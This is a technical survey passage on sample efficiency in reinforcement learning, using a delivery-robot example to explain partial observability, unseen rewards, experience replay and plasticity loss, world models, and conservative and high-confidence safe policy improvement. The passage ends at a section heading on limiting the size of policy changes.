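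Liu and colleagues proved that a learner can find a near-optimal policy for such problems in a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with S, H, 1/α, 1/ε and the number of possible observations, O. In the wider form of the problem, this number also grows with A to the power m. Their algorithm keeps every model that explains the data almost as well as the best one. It picks the model with the highest predicted reward, follows that model's best policy, and uses the new data to rule out models that no longer fit. When the learner needs several observations to tell states apart, it follows the policy for part of the episode and then acts at random to gather information about the hidden state.

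In *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) worked out how many of these extra trials are unavoidable. The table leaves out powers of H and logarithms, and the middle rows assume many kinds of observation.

| What the learner sees | Enough episodes | Episodes no method can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The full state | SA/ε² | SA/ε² |
| Observations that each reveal a little | S²OA/(α²ε²) | S√O·A/(α²ε²) |
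| Revealing sequences of m observations | S²OAᵐ/(α²ε²) | (S^1.5 + SA)√O·Aᵐ⁻¹/(α²ε²) |
| Nothing useful until the end | about Aᴴ, times smaller factors | exponential in H |

In both middle rows, α and ε appear as a product. In Chen and colleagues' hard case, a good choice leads to the better hidden state in a fraction ε of episodes, and that state changes the observations only slightly. The visible difference is therefore about ε × α, and the number of episodes needed grows as the inverse square of that difference, as it did with the gap between the corridors. Replacing the 55% microphone with the 90% one lowers the upper bound by a factor of 64.

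The problem in the third row contains a small combination lock. If the robot must take m − 1 particular actions before anything becomes visible, it has to find them among Aᵐ⁻¹ possible sequences. The number of trials also grows faster with the number of hidden states. With 100 hidden states, the factor S^1.5 is 1,000, ten times the corresponding factor for a fully observed problem.

Chen and colleagues found that regret also grows faster when the actions that provide information are not the ones that earn reward. Suppose the robot can learn where the crew is only by stopping at the front desk, which makes the delivery fail. In the worst case, its regret over T trips grows as T^(2/3), compared with the square root of T if ordinary trips reveal the crew's location. Over a million trips, ignoring other factors, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000.

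These results count trips and leave out computing time. Liu and colleagues note that their algorithm is impractical to run as written, and that finding the best policy can be intractable even for someone who knows the model exactly. Polynomial bounds on the number of trips can also be very large. They are most useful for showing which features of a problem increase the number of trips needed.

### Inputs that do not matter

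Adding sensors can raise α, but it also adds readings irrelevant to the task. With 20 on-off inputs, the robot can encounter over a million combinations. If only three inputs matter, it would only need to distinguish eight combinations, but it doesn't know which three inputs matter.

Efroni, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information*, showed that when only a few inputs matter, the number of episodes a learner needs does not have to grow in proportion to the number of possible input combinations. With d inputs of S values each, of which at most k matter, ordinary methods need a number of episodes polynomial in Sᵈ. Their algorithm, ExoRL, needs a number polynomial in Sᵏ and the logarithm of d. Increasing the number of inputs from 20 to 400 only doubles that logarithm.

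A robot can't always test each input before learning the task, because an action may affect an input only in some remote state, and the robot can't plan a route there until it knows which inputs matter. A robot that lets an irrelevant input influence its choices also creates a link between that input and its surroundings. If it goes down corridor A whenever a wall display is blue, blue displays and corridor A will appear together in its log. ExoRL avoids creating such links by building up a set of exploratory policies that respond only to relevant inputs.

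The saving depends on strong assumptions. The designers must know an upper limit on the number of relevant inputs, and the robot must be able to reach every reachable relevant state with at least some minimum probability. The irrelevant inputs must also change independently of the relevant ones. The weather outside the window may meet this last condition, but the wet floor sign from the previous section does not, because the crew that blocks the corridor also moves the sign.

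### Rewards that go unseen

The robot also may not find out how a delivery went. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study problems where every action earns a reward but a second process, the monitor, determines whether the learner sees it. The monitor might be a supervisor who goes home in the evening or a sensor that covers only one floor. Their theory assumes a truthful monitor, which shows either the real reward or nothing.

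If recipients confirm a random 5% of deliveries, the robot needs 20 times as many trips to compare the corridors, or 5,800 down each. Kazemipour and colleagues proved that the number of trials their algorithm needs also grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. They also showed that essentially no method can avoid this factor in simple bandit problems.

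Accurate reports can still be unrepresentative. If recipients report every failure but only one success in ten, corridor A will appear to succeed 29% of the time, even though each report is correct. A robot that treats this figure as A's true success rate will badly underrate A.

Optimism, the usual remedy for underestimates, can fail when a learner can't always see its rewards. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives the example of a learner that can see what coins are worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic learner assumes that coins of unknown value are all valuable and takes the nearest. It never learns that a more distant coin is worth more, because taking a coin without pressing the button doesn't reveal its value. To find out, it has to press the button, even though that looks worse than taking the nearest coin.

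Some rewards may never become visible. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) points out that convergence guarantees for learning a table of rewards require a nonzero chance of seeing each one. When some rewards can never be seen, Kazemipour and colleagues have the learner assume the worst about them. In their illustration, one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure chest whose contents the learner can never observe. After enough attempts to look, the learner chooses the gold. It may miss the treasure, but it could not have learned from experience that the treasure was there.

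A learner that was pessimistic from the start would be less likely to look for rewards that are merely hard to see. The algorithm therefore sets aside some episodes for making unseen rewards visible, and these episodes become rarer over time. In one test, the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time when switched on, and some squares carried a hidden penalty that it never showed. The algorithm learned to avoid those squares, while the best earlier method kept visiting them. It did better than that method on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and about equally well on the other five. All the tasks were small simulated worlds in which the learner could count its visits to each state.

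### Evidence that expires

Every bound so far assumes that the unknown rules stay the same between episodes. If the corridors' odds change before the robot has made about 580 trips, its evidence will be out of date before it has collected enough. The next table shows how long the building would have to stay unchanged, assuming 100 trips a day.

| Problem | Trips needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two corridors, every outcome seen | 580 | 6 days |
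| Two corridors, one outcome in 20 seen | 11,600 | 4 months |
| Ten identical junctions | up to 1,024 | 10 days |
| Twenty identical junctions | up to 1,048,576 | 29 years |

The same formula shows what a robot can learn in a given time. If the odds stay the same for only 100 trips, the robot can reliably detect a gap of about 24 percentage points between the corridors, but not one of 10. A better step size would not change this, because the step size only affects how the robot weighs evidence it already has.

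When the odds keep changing, the robot does better by acting on evidence that would fail a conventional test than by reaching the standard just before the next change. Suppose the odds change every 580 trips, and the robot knows when. If it spends all 580 trips testing the two corridors equally, it loses 29 deliveries compared with always taking A, the same on average as choosing a corridor by coin flip and staying with it. If it tests each corridor 65 times and then stays with the one that did better, it picks the wrong one about 9% of the time but loses only about 11 deliveries.

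Gazi and colleagues identify scarce interaction and changing surroundings as the two main obstacles to reinforcement learning in practice. They contrast health apps with the program that beat champion players at the racing game Gran Turismo. That program trained entirely in an accurate simulator, and the game's rules did not change between races, so it could race with a fixed policy. A health app has no such simulator and can't experiment much on its users, and within a few years the technology and the population it serves may both have changed.

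### Getting by with fewer trials

**Prior knowledge** removes possibilities that the robot would otherwise have to test. If someone tells it that one corridor is clear 80% of the time and the other 70%, but not which is which, it can stop as soon as one of the two explanations is 19 times as likely as the other. For 95% reliability, that takes about 100 trips on average, compared with at least 316 without the hint. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the advantage of stopping early depends on knowing the two values. In Kazemipour and colleagues' test with the 5% monitor, a learner that already knew how the monitor worked needed 30% fewer steps. If the robot is given the wrong pair of rates, it will still stop early, but 95% reliability is no longer guaranteed.

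**Better sensors** help most where state is hidden, as in the microphone and junction-light examples. They can also help when no state is hidden. A camera that records both corridors on every trip cuts the trips needed from 580 to 290 if blockages in the two corridors are unrelated. If both corridors are busy at the same times, comparing them trip by trip cancels part of the shared variation and reduces the number further.

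The extra sensors may be needed only during training. A simulator provides the true state, and a test building can have cameras that the finished robot won't have. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, analyze two common ways to use this extra information.

One way is to train an expert that sees everything and have the robot copy it. This can go wrong even when the robot's observations are informative. Suppose the expert can see around corners, and takes A when it is clear and B otherwise. A robot that can only match how often the expert takes each route will take A on 80% of trips without knowing whether it is clear. It completes 78% of its deliveries, fewer than if it always took A. It also never learns to stop and listen, because the expert had no reason to. Cai and colleagues proved that copying is efficient,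 in both trials and computing time, if the learner can work out the current state from the previous state, its last action and its current observation.

The other method gives the true state only to the part of the system that evaluates actions, while the policy uses ordinary observations. Cai and colleagues' version also estimates how likely each hidden state is. It needs a polynomial number of trials in problems where copying fails, although its computing time grows somewhat faster than any polynomial.

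Cai and colleagues describe earlier work in which a polynomial number of trials is enough, without any weakly revealing condition, even though the learner sees the hidden states only after each episode. The computation may still be intractable. If the company shows the robot a recording of its route each time it gets lost among the 20 junctions, the robot can find its first wrong turn and correct it on the next trip.

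**Pooling** lets many machines gather evidence before it goes out of date. A hundred robots sharing one log would each need fewer than six trips to reach 580, which they could make well within a day. But their trips must be comparable, unlike those from the two buildings with different cleaning routines. The trips must also be reasonably independent. If one trolley blocks many robots on the same morning, their reports largely repeat each other. With a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes, 100 simultaneous trips down a corridor estimate its clear rate no more precisely than about nine independent trips.

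**Accepting a coarser answer** is often the easiest way to reduce the number of trials. Doubling the permitted shortfall cuts the trials to a quarter, so if the designers of the robot on its rounds accepted a loss of 2 out of 10, it would need 15,000 trials instead of 60,000. In the example of the two corridors, if the company accepts any corridor within ten percentage points of the best, both qualify and the robot needs no trials.

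Designers can also prepare for a change of goal. Steier describes reward-free exploration, in which the learner maps its surroundings before anyone specifies a reward. In the basic case, this requires S times as many rounds, which would raise the robot's 60,000 to 1.2 million. The same data will support a near-optimal policy for any goal the managers choose later, although the map will become inaccurate if the building changes.

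## Learning more from each trial by reusing data

The robot can also train again on records of trips it has already made. This takes only computing time, and many reinforcement learning systems depend on it when trials are slow or expensive. But a neural network trained too often on the same records can lose its ability to learn from new ones.

### How replay works

Suppose the robot updates its estimate once after each trip and then discards the outcome. With a step size of 0.1, its starting guess still has 59% of the weight after five trips down corridor A, because 0.9⁵ is 0.59. If the robot instead stores the five outcomes and goes through them ten times, updating on each one, the starting guess keeps only 0.5% of the weight, and the estimate ends up close to the average of the five outcomes.

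This method is called experience replay. After each action, the learner stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in a memory called a replay buffer. It then draws a random batch of stored records, often several hundred, and makes one update from the batch. The replay ratio is the number of these updates per action, so at a ratio of 32 the learner makes 32 updates per action. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the updates as a loop inside the main training loop, repeated a set number of times before the system collects more data.

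Replay helps most when rewards arrive late. Suppose the robot on the route with ten identical junctions now has a sensor that tells them apart. Q-learning passes a reward back one step at a time. If the robot updates each junction once per trip, in the order it passed them, the first successful delivery raises only the value of the last junction, and it takes ten successful trips to raise the value of the first. If the robot instead replays one successful trip ten times, it can raise the first junction's value after a single delivery.

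Replay does not add evidence. Five trips through corridor A leave a standard error of √(0.16/5), or about 18 percentage points, however many times the robot replays them. If B has the better record by luck, replay only makes the robot follow that record more closely. The penalties and bonuses for uncertainty described earlier must therefore be based on the number of trips, not the number of updates. A robot that counted updates would treat five trips replayed a thousand times as 5,000 trips and put its standard error at 0.6 percentage points.

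Drawing at random from a growing buffer also replays older records more often than newer ones. Suppose the robot replays one randomly chosen trip after each new one. By its thousandth trip, it will have replayed the tenth trip 4.7 times on average and the 500th 0.7 times. A higher replay ratio multiplies both figures.

### The primacy bias

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a program can overfit its early experience at the expense of later learning, a tendency they named the primacy bias. In an extreme test, they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions. They collected 100 records, updated the networks 100,000 times on those alone, and then went back to one update per step. The program had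 still not recovered after almost a million new records.

That training setup is unrealistic, but the same program also did badly with an ordinary replay ratio of 9. Nikishin and colleagues then gave the program's stored records to a copy with fresh weights, which learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The failing program had therefore collected good enough data, but its networks could no longer learn from it.

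To fix this, they reset the networks to random weights every 200,000 steps and kept the buffer. The table shows average scores on ten simulated control tasks, excluding the top and bottom quarters of the results.

| Replay ratio | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

More reuse only lowered the score without resets, but with resets the score rose as the ratio increased to 32, then fell slowly. At a ratio of 1, resets hurt performance, probably because there was little damage to undo.

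Resets help because a fresh network starts with a large and varied buffer. After 200,000 steps, the first 100 records make up 0.05% of it. In a similar system that learns from images, Nikishin and colleagues emptied the buffer at each reset, and the system had to learn almost from scratch. Penalizing large weights, a milder remedy, failed in the extreme test at all 11 strengths they tried.

### What a reset would cost in service

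A reset network performs badly until it has relearned its task. This usually takes a few thousand steps in simulation, but a delivery robot would fail real deliveries during that time. Nikishin and colleagues suggest training the new network on the buffer before it acts, or mixing its actions with those of the old network for a while.

*AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) avoids the drop by keeping two networks, one that acts and one that learns from the shared buffer. At fixed intervals they swap roles, and the network that has just stopped acting gets new random weights. A freshly reset network therefore never controls the robot. Across four simulated robots and replay ratios of 1 and 4, AltNet's average return throughout training was about 38% higher than SAC's and 12% higher than with ordinary resets. A version with two smaller networks did about as well, so the advantage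 did not come from having more weights.

AltNet swaps its networks on a schedule, not after a test, so after deployment someone would still have to check each new network before it took over. It also depends on a long log of past experience. Performance fell when Maheshwari and colleagues cut the log from a million records to 400,000. But a long log can be a problem when a robot's building changes. If builders narrowed corridor A last month, a network that relearns from the full log will partly relearn the old corridor, while a shorter log gives it less data to recover with after a reset. A reset also doesn't remove any false correlations from the log.

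### Noise, inflated values and lost plasticity

At least three different things can go wrong at a high replay ratio, and each has its own test. Researchers often describe them all as overfitting or as a loss of plasticity (the ability to keep learning).

| Failure | What happens | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting noise | The network memorizes chance outcomes | Compare its accuracy on recorded trips with its accuracy on trips held back from training |
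| Overestimating values | The network predicts more reward than the policy earns | Compare predicted reward with achieved reward |
| Losing plasticity | New records stop improving the network | Train a fresh network on the same records |

A network can fit noise more closely than a simple table of clear rates, which only stores averages. If the robot's network also receives the time and the battery level, it may learn that A is blocked at 10:42 when the battery is at 61%. It would then predict all five recorded trips perfectly, but what it learned wouldn't help it predict the sixth. A fresh network trained on the same log could memorize the same coincidences, so resetting the network is not a reliable fix.

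Overestimation is partly the maximization bias from earlier, but replay can add to it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe a loop that starts when an action earns a reward. Raising the value of that action in one situation also raises it in the next, because the network treats similar situations alike. The same action then has the highest value there too, so it feeds back into the target for the first situation. If the learner keeps replaying this record, the value Q approaches the solution of

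Q = r + γQ, which is r/(1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this loop can turn a single reward of 1 into a value of 100. Chen and colleagues broke the loop by preventing the target from using the action that had just earned the reward. This clearly helped in the Atari game Alien, where rewards are frequent, but made less difference in three other games and sometimes slightly lowered the score.

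Inflated values and lost plasticity can occur separately. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained 612 programs with very wide networks and no normalization, because this setup often fails. On one running task at a replay ratio of 16, more than three quarters of the monitored units in the value network became dormant (almost inactive), but the scores kept rising and the estimated values stayed within bounds. On a walking task at a ratio of 4, the values kept growing, and an automatic guard stopped 31 of 64 runs within 80,000 steps because the training error had exploded.

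Early growth in the values helped predict failure. Bu and colleagues measured this growth over the first 10,000 steps after a warm-up. It put pairs of runs in the right order of failure 78% of the time on the walking task and 98% of the time on a second task. The share of dormant units predicted failure no better than chance. Dormant units were still harmful, since resets improved the final score in all six pairs of runs compared on the running task. In networks of ordinary size, the values stayed within bounds on the walking task even at a ratio of 16, but that test lasted only 40,000 steps.

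Reducing overestimation does not always improve performance either. *Deep Double Q-learning* trained two value networks on separate halves of the data. This reduced overestimation more than any other version did, but scores fell substantially, perhaps because each network had less data to generalize from.

### Raising the ratio safely

Later methods try to prevent the damage so that the system needs fewer resets, or none. Some use ensembles to counter overestimation. REDQ, from 2021, trains many value networks and computes each target from a random few, so one network's chance overestimate has less influence.

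Normalization rescales the signals inside a network, which makes the values less likely to grow out of control. In Bu and colleagues' walking task, the guard stopped 17 of 32 ordinary runs and none of the 32 with layer normalization, a common form of the technique. But the normalized runs ended with a lower median score, so stable values did not mean better behavior. More recent designs such as BRO and SimBa combine normalization with larger networks. Ma and colleagues credit this combination for BRO's tolerance of high replay ratios.

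Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *R2R2* that these methods leave another problem unsolved. Many systems convert each observation into internal features and train those features to predict the next ones. At 20 updates per step, they found that the features in one such system, TD7, became increasingly redundant, as measured by the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent features the network is using. Their method penalizes features that vary together or hardly vary at all.

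They tested it on 11 simulated control tasks. At a ratio of 20, TD7 scored 1.02 relative to its own score at a ratio of 1, so twenty times as many updates gained almost nothing. Adding the penalties raised the score to 1.24. TD7 with layer normalization fell to 0.88 at the higher ratio, and the penalties raised it to 1.10. SimbaV2, a larger and heavily normalized network, scored 1.20 at a ratio of 20 without the penalties. It scored 1.34 when it also learned to predict its next features. Adding the penalties to that version raised the score to 1.38, but this gain was well within the margin of error.

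The improvement in scores is better supported than the explanation for it. At a ratio of 1, the penalties improved the score slightly while lowering the effective rank on the task examined from 76.5 to 65. Song and colleagues interpret this drop as useful compression, so a low rank can mean either efficient features or damaged ones. Bu and colleagues' programs also kept learning after their rank had collapsed.

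More updates can help up to a point and then hurt. Maheshwari and colleagues trained SAC at four replay ratios, with these results:

| Replay ratio | Return after 300,000 steps | Return after 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | 191 |
| 4 | 171 | 255 |
| 8 | 80 | 294 |
| 32 | 121 | 162 |

A ratio of 8 gave the worst result at the first check and the best at the second, so a short trial could easily have led to the wrong choice. AltNet, at a ratio of 4, scored 313 and 386 at the two checks.

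The best ratio also depends on the task. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported testing their own algorithm at ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on four Atari games. The algorithm did well at about 4 in Alien and Amidar, kept improving up to 8 in BankHeist, and did best at low ratios in Breakout. The researchers suggest that extra reuse strengthens the weak learning signal in BankHeist, where rewards are rarer. Their algorithm also resets any layer in which a few weights have grown far larger than the rest. These resets clearly helped in Alien but did little in the other games, possibly because they also erase useful structure.

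*Deep Double Q-learning* scored higher on a set of 11 Atari games with one update for every eight actions than with one for every four. The paper's explanation is that each update can change how the program behaves, so with fewer updates, the buffer holds more experience from each version of the policy and its contents change more slowly. The delivery robot's designers would therefore have to find a suitable ratio of updates to actions on their own task and check it over a long enough run.

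### Practice inside a world model

Nikishin and colleagues compare the replay buffer to a simple model of the world, because it records what happened after a given action in a given situation. A world model is a learned simulator that also predicts the results of actions the system has never tried, so a policy can practice on simulated trips as well as recorded ones. Song and colleagues list such generated data among the ways to limit overfitting at high replay ratios. Some developers also use world models to train physical robots.

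Like replayed trips, imagined trips add no evidence about the real corridors. Suppose the robot builds its model from five real trips down each corridor. A million imagined trips down A would estimate the model's clear rate for A to within about 0.04 percentage points. But the model's rate came from five real trips, so it still typically differs from the corridor's true rate by 18 points.

A world model also creates a risk that replay does not, because it can make wrong predictions about events that never happened and so aren't in the buffer. Suppose the robot has always slowed down near trolleys. Its model has no data on passing them at full speed, and might predict that the robot will slip past and arrive early. A policy that practices in the model will learn to take this shortcut, because it earns more imagined reward than any route the model predicts accurately. This is called model exploitation.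 It resembles choosing the corridor with the luckiest record, but the policy can compare thousands of imagined plans, so the plan it chooses is more likely to look best because of an error.

Errors also build up over long imagined trips. If the model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, it gets ten steps in a row right only 60% of the time and twenty in a row 36%. Designers can keep imagined trips short and start each one from a recorded situation. They can also penalize disagreement among several models, as SCORE does with its value networks. But none of the models would have data on full speed near a trolley, so they could agree and still be wrong. Only real trips can show whether their predictions are right, and such a trip may end in a collision.

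A safer option is to learn a predictive model without training the policy on simulated experience. TD7 and the extended SimbaV2 learn to predict the next features, but only to improve the features themselves. The rewards and outcomes that train the policy still come from real records, so there are no simulated rewards to exploit.

Replay alone can also be competitive. Chen and colleagues compared published methods on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps of experience in each. A score of 1 is human level. Again leaving out the top and bottom quarters of results, their own replay-based method scored 1.07, and BBF, which combines heavy replay with resets, scored 1.05. The best method built on a world model scored 0.64. The methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show that practice in a model caused the gap.

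### How much the benchmarks say about noisy deployments

Most of these experiments used simulators in which the same action in the same state leads to the same result. They are therefore good evidence about inflated values and lost plasticity. For example, the four-legged robot's failure after heavy early training could not have come from unlucky outcomes. But the experiments are weak evidence about fitting noise, because there was little noise to fit. In the corridor problem, by contrast, the result of a single trip down A has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points.

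Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tested the connection directly by adding random noise to simulated robots' observations or actions. They argue that noise should average out if the learner weights all its records equally, but that a network that has lost plasticity gives too much weight to early ones. If so, resets should help more as noise increases. They trained SAC on three tasks at replay ratios of 1, 4 and 8, with five runs per setting.

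Even mild sensor noise seriously hurt performance on the two harder tasks. Averaged over the three tasks, the relative advantage of resets grew with sensor noise, as predicted. Resets also helped when actions were noisy, but their advantage did not grow with the noise. The advantage varied widely between tasks. Most of it came from the four-legged robot, while on a humanoid walking task all the methods did about equally badly at the highest level of sensor noise.

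To measure plasticity, Bordne and Biedenkapp trained each network to match its own predictions with small random changes added, and recorded how much of the error it removed in a fixed number of updates. On the harder tasks, noise reduced plasticity, and networks with less plasticity tended to score lower. On the easiest task, noise left the networks more plastic, perhaps because it stopped them from settling on a simple behavior early. In the worst failure, the value estimates for the four-legged robot exploded under sensor noise. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that keeping value estimates stable matters more in these settings than preventing overfitting to early noise, though they did not test the proposed mechanism.

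Nikishin and colleagues had earlier found a hint that randomness matters. They varied how many real rewards they added up for each target before relying on an estimate, since longer sums vary more from one attempt to the next. In one Atari system, resets made no difference with sums of three rewards but improved scores by up to 40% with sums of 20.

These results suggest that noise makes heavy reuse riskier, but they do not give a safe replay ratio for the delivery robot. Bordne and Biedenkapp drew fresh noise at every step and used the same noise level for every sensor reading, whereas a blocked corridor can affect many trips in a row. The robot also gets only one outcome per delivery, while each simulated run had a million steps. Bordne and Biedenkapp call for benchmarks with random dynamics, random delays and realistic sensor noise.

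## Limiting and testing updates before they take effect

Careful learning makes a bad update less likely but can't rule one out, so designers can add separate protections that limit what an update can do or test it before it controls the robot. Most of these methods compare the update with a baseline policy, the tested policy already in use. Suppose the delivery robot's baseline is to take corridor B, which is known to be clear on 70% of trips, and the robot has never tried corridor A.

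| What the method limits | What it promises | What it assumes | Cost in trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses during learning | Total reward stays above a set share of the baseline's | A baseline with a known or measurable success rate, and stable odds | Extra baseline trips to pay for each experiment |
| Quality of the new policy | The new policy is unlikely to fall below a set floor | A log that covers the new policy's choices, and stable odds | Hundreds for a single choice, up to millions for long tasks |
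| Size of the change | Behavior changes only a little per update | A way to measure the change | No test trials, but more updates |
| Actions | Specified harms stay unlikely | A list of harms and a model of what leads to them | None if the physics is known, many if the risks have to be learned |

### Losses during learning

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. If the company accepts a loss of a fraction α, and the baseline earns μ₀ per trial on average, its budget after t trials is

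budget = total expected reward so far − (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

The budget must never fall below zero. It counts expected rewards, so a run of bad luck does not break the rule.

With a 10% allowance, the robot has to average at least 0.63 deliveries per trip. Trips down B average 0.70, which is 0.07 above that minimum. The robot has no data on A, so it has to assume that A is never clear and that a trip down it falls 0.63 short. It therefore needs nine trips down B to make up for its first trip down A. This number falls as evidence builds up. Once the robot is confident that A is clear at least 49% of the time, two trips down B make up for one down A, and at 63% it no longer needs any.

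Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, picks the action with the highest optimistic score, then uses pessimistic scores to check whether that action could push the budget below zero. If it might, the algorithm takes the baseline instead. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the budget never falls below zero while the system runs. With K alternatives, the algorithm's regret exceeds that of an ordinary optimistic learner by about K/(αμ₀), ignoring a logarithmic factor. Building up the whole budget first and then exploring freely is simpler, but it multiplies the regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 14 for the robot. Wu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid regret of order K/(αμ₀) in the worst case, even if the limit applies only to the final total.

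A limit on total reward still allows a long run of failures. After 1,000 trips down B, the robot has a budget of 70 deliveries, enough to fail 111 times in a row. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which requires every choice to reach the required share of the baseline's reward. Under this rule, the robot could never make its first trip down A. The rule is practical only when options share features, so that the learner can use its experience with familiar options to learn about new ones. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) limits the rewards the learner actually receives instead of the expected ones, but it assumes that the baseline's reward is a known constant. A robot that always took B would have a 30% chance of breaking this rule on its first trip.

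If the baseline's success rate is uncertain, a cautious learner may explore too little. Suppose the reward is minutes saved, and both routes begin with the same lift ride, whose duration the robot knows only roughly. If the robot sets separate bounds for the two routes, it will assume a slow ride for the new route and a fast one for the baseline, even though it is the same ride. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, bounds the difference between the two options directly, so the shared uncertainty cancels. In Cheng's experiments, the learner had to fall back on the baseline far less often.

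A baseline that occasionally takes each action also reduces the loss incurred while learning, because its own choices provide evidence about the alternatives. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) uses this evidence to limit the expected loss relative to the baseline, which grows only logarithmically with the number of trials. The paper cautions that a guarantee for one type of limit or feedback may not carry over to another, so designers have to check a guarantee's assumptions before relying on it.

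In tasks with several steps, returning to the baseline may not stop the losses at once. If the robot tries a new route and ends up in a distant wing with a low battery, the baseline will also do badly until the robot has recharged. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020), the learner therefore checks each new policy before using it for a stretch of time. It adds up pessimistic estimates of how well that policy and all earlier ones perform, and uses the baseline instead if the sum might fall below the limit. The learner may have to spend some steps on the baseline, and these grow with the square root of the total number of steps. If the task restarts after a fixed number of steps, the steps spent on the baseline grow only logarithmically.

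A test of the method used a simulated store whose manager decides each month how much stock to order. The constrained learner never broke the limit in 100 runs of 70,000 steps, while an unconstrained one often did early on. The constrained learner improved more slowly, and a stricter limit meant a longer delay.

### Quality of the new policy

Designers can also keep using the baseline until a new policy passes a test. In high-confidence policy improvement, they set a performance floor and an error rate δ. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls an algorithm safe if its chance of proposing a policy below the floor is at most δ, no matter how its settings are tuned.

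The test can use the baseline policy's log, so the new policy doesn't have to run first. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) describes the usual method, importance sampling, which weights each recorded trip by the probability that the new policy would make the same choices, divided by the probability that the baseline would.

Suppose the old policy took B on 90% of trips and A on the other 10%, and the new one always takes A. Recorded trips down A get a weight of 10 and trips down B a weight of zero. If the log has 1,000 trips and 80 of the 100 trips down A were clear, the estimated success rate is 80 × 10/1,000, or 80%. This method is right on average, but its standard error here is 8.6 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if the new policy had made 1,000 trips itself. The usual 95% lower bound is then about 66%, which is below the old policy's 71% success rate,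 so the new policy fails the test even though it is better.

Longer tasks are harder because the weights multiply. If the old policy turned left or right at random at each of ten junctions, only one recorded trip in 1,024 would match any given new route, and that trip would have a weight of 1,024. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) cites a proof that the amount of data this approach needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

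A few very large weights also make the estimate's error hard to bound. Strict bounds become very wide, and narrower ones, such as those from a t-test, assume that averages follow a bell curve, which may be false. Researchers therefore call a policy "semi-safe" if it passes only a test based on the narrower bounds.

Testing more candidates raises the chance that one passes by luck. If 20 candidates are all only as good as the baseline and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. *SNPL* (2025) first narrows the list of candidates in a way that depends little on quirks of the data, then widens its error bounds to account for choosing among those that remain. If no candidate passes, it keeps the baseline. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022), testing is repeated, and each released policy collects the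 data for testing the next one.

In Laroche and colleagues' own method, SPIBB, the new policy may change an action's probability in a given situation only if the log contains at least a minimum number of examples of that action in that situation. Otherwise, the action keeps its baseline probability.

Suppose the baseline uses three corridors and the minimum is 20 trips. The log shows 60 trips down B, 30 down A and 10 down C, and all 10 trips down C were clear. A learner that follows the best record would send every trip down C. Because C has fewer than 20 trips, SPIBB leaves its share at 10% and gives the other 90% to whichever of A and B has the better record. A variant that may reduce C's share but not raise it did better in most of Laroche and colleagues' experiments, although it has no guarantee.

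SPIBB guarantees that, with high probability, the new policy is no more than a set amount worse than the baseline, but the proof can require an enormous minimum number of examples of each action. In one test task, a grid of 25 positions with four moves, the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. To limit the shortfall to 0.1 with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 33 million examples of each action, not counting any improvement estimated from the log. In practice, the experiments used minimums such as 10 or 20.

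The experiments supported these much lower minimums. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random datasets for the grid task. Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced terrible policies, even from large datasets, because the baseline had tried some actions only once or twice. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs, except in a few cases with very small datasets and low minimums. But when the baseline was poor, ordinary learning did better on small datasets, because SPIBB copied too many of the baseline's bad choices. The researchers also tested a neural-network version of SPIBB, which estimates counts from similar situations, on a simulated helicopter. It beat the baseline, while an ordinary network did worse than the baseline.

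Counting examples protects against chance but not against confounding. Under the day-and-night schedule from the first section, the robot succeeds on 75% of trips, but B wrongly looks better in its log, so after enough trips SPIBB will switch entirely to B. Always choosing B succeeds on only 70% of trips, so the update makes the robot worse even though it is based on thousands of examples.

### Size of the change

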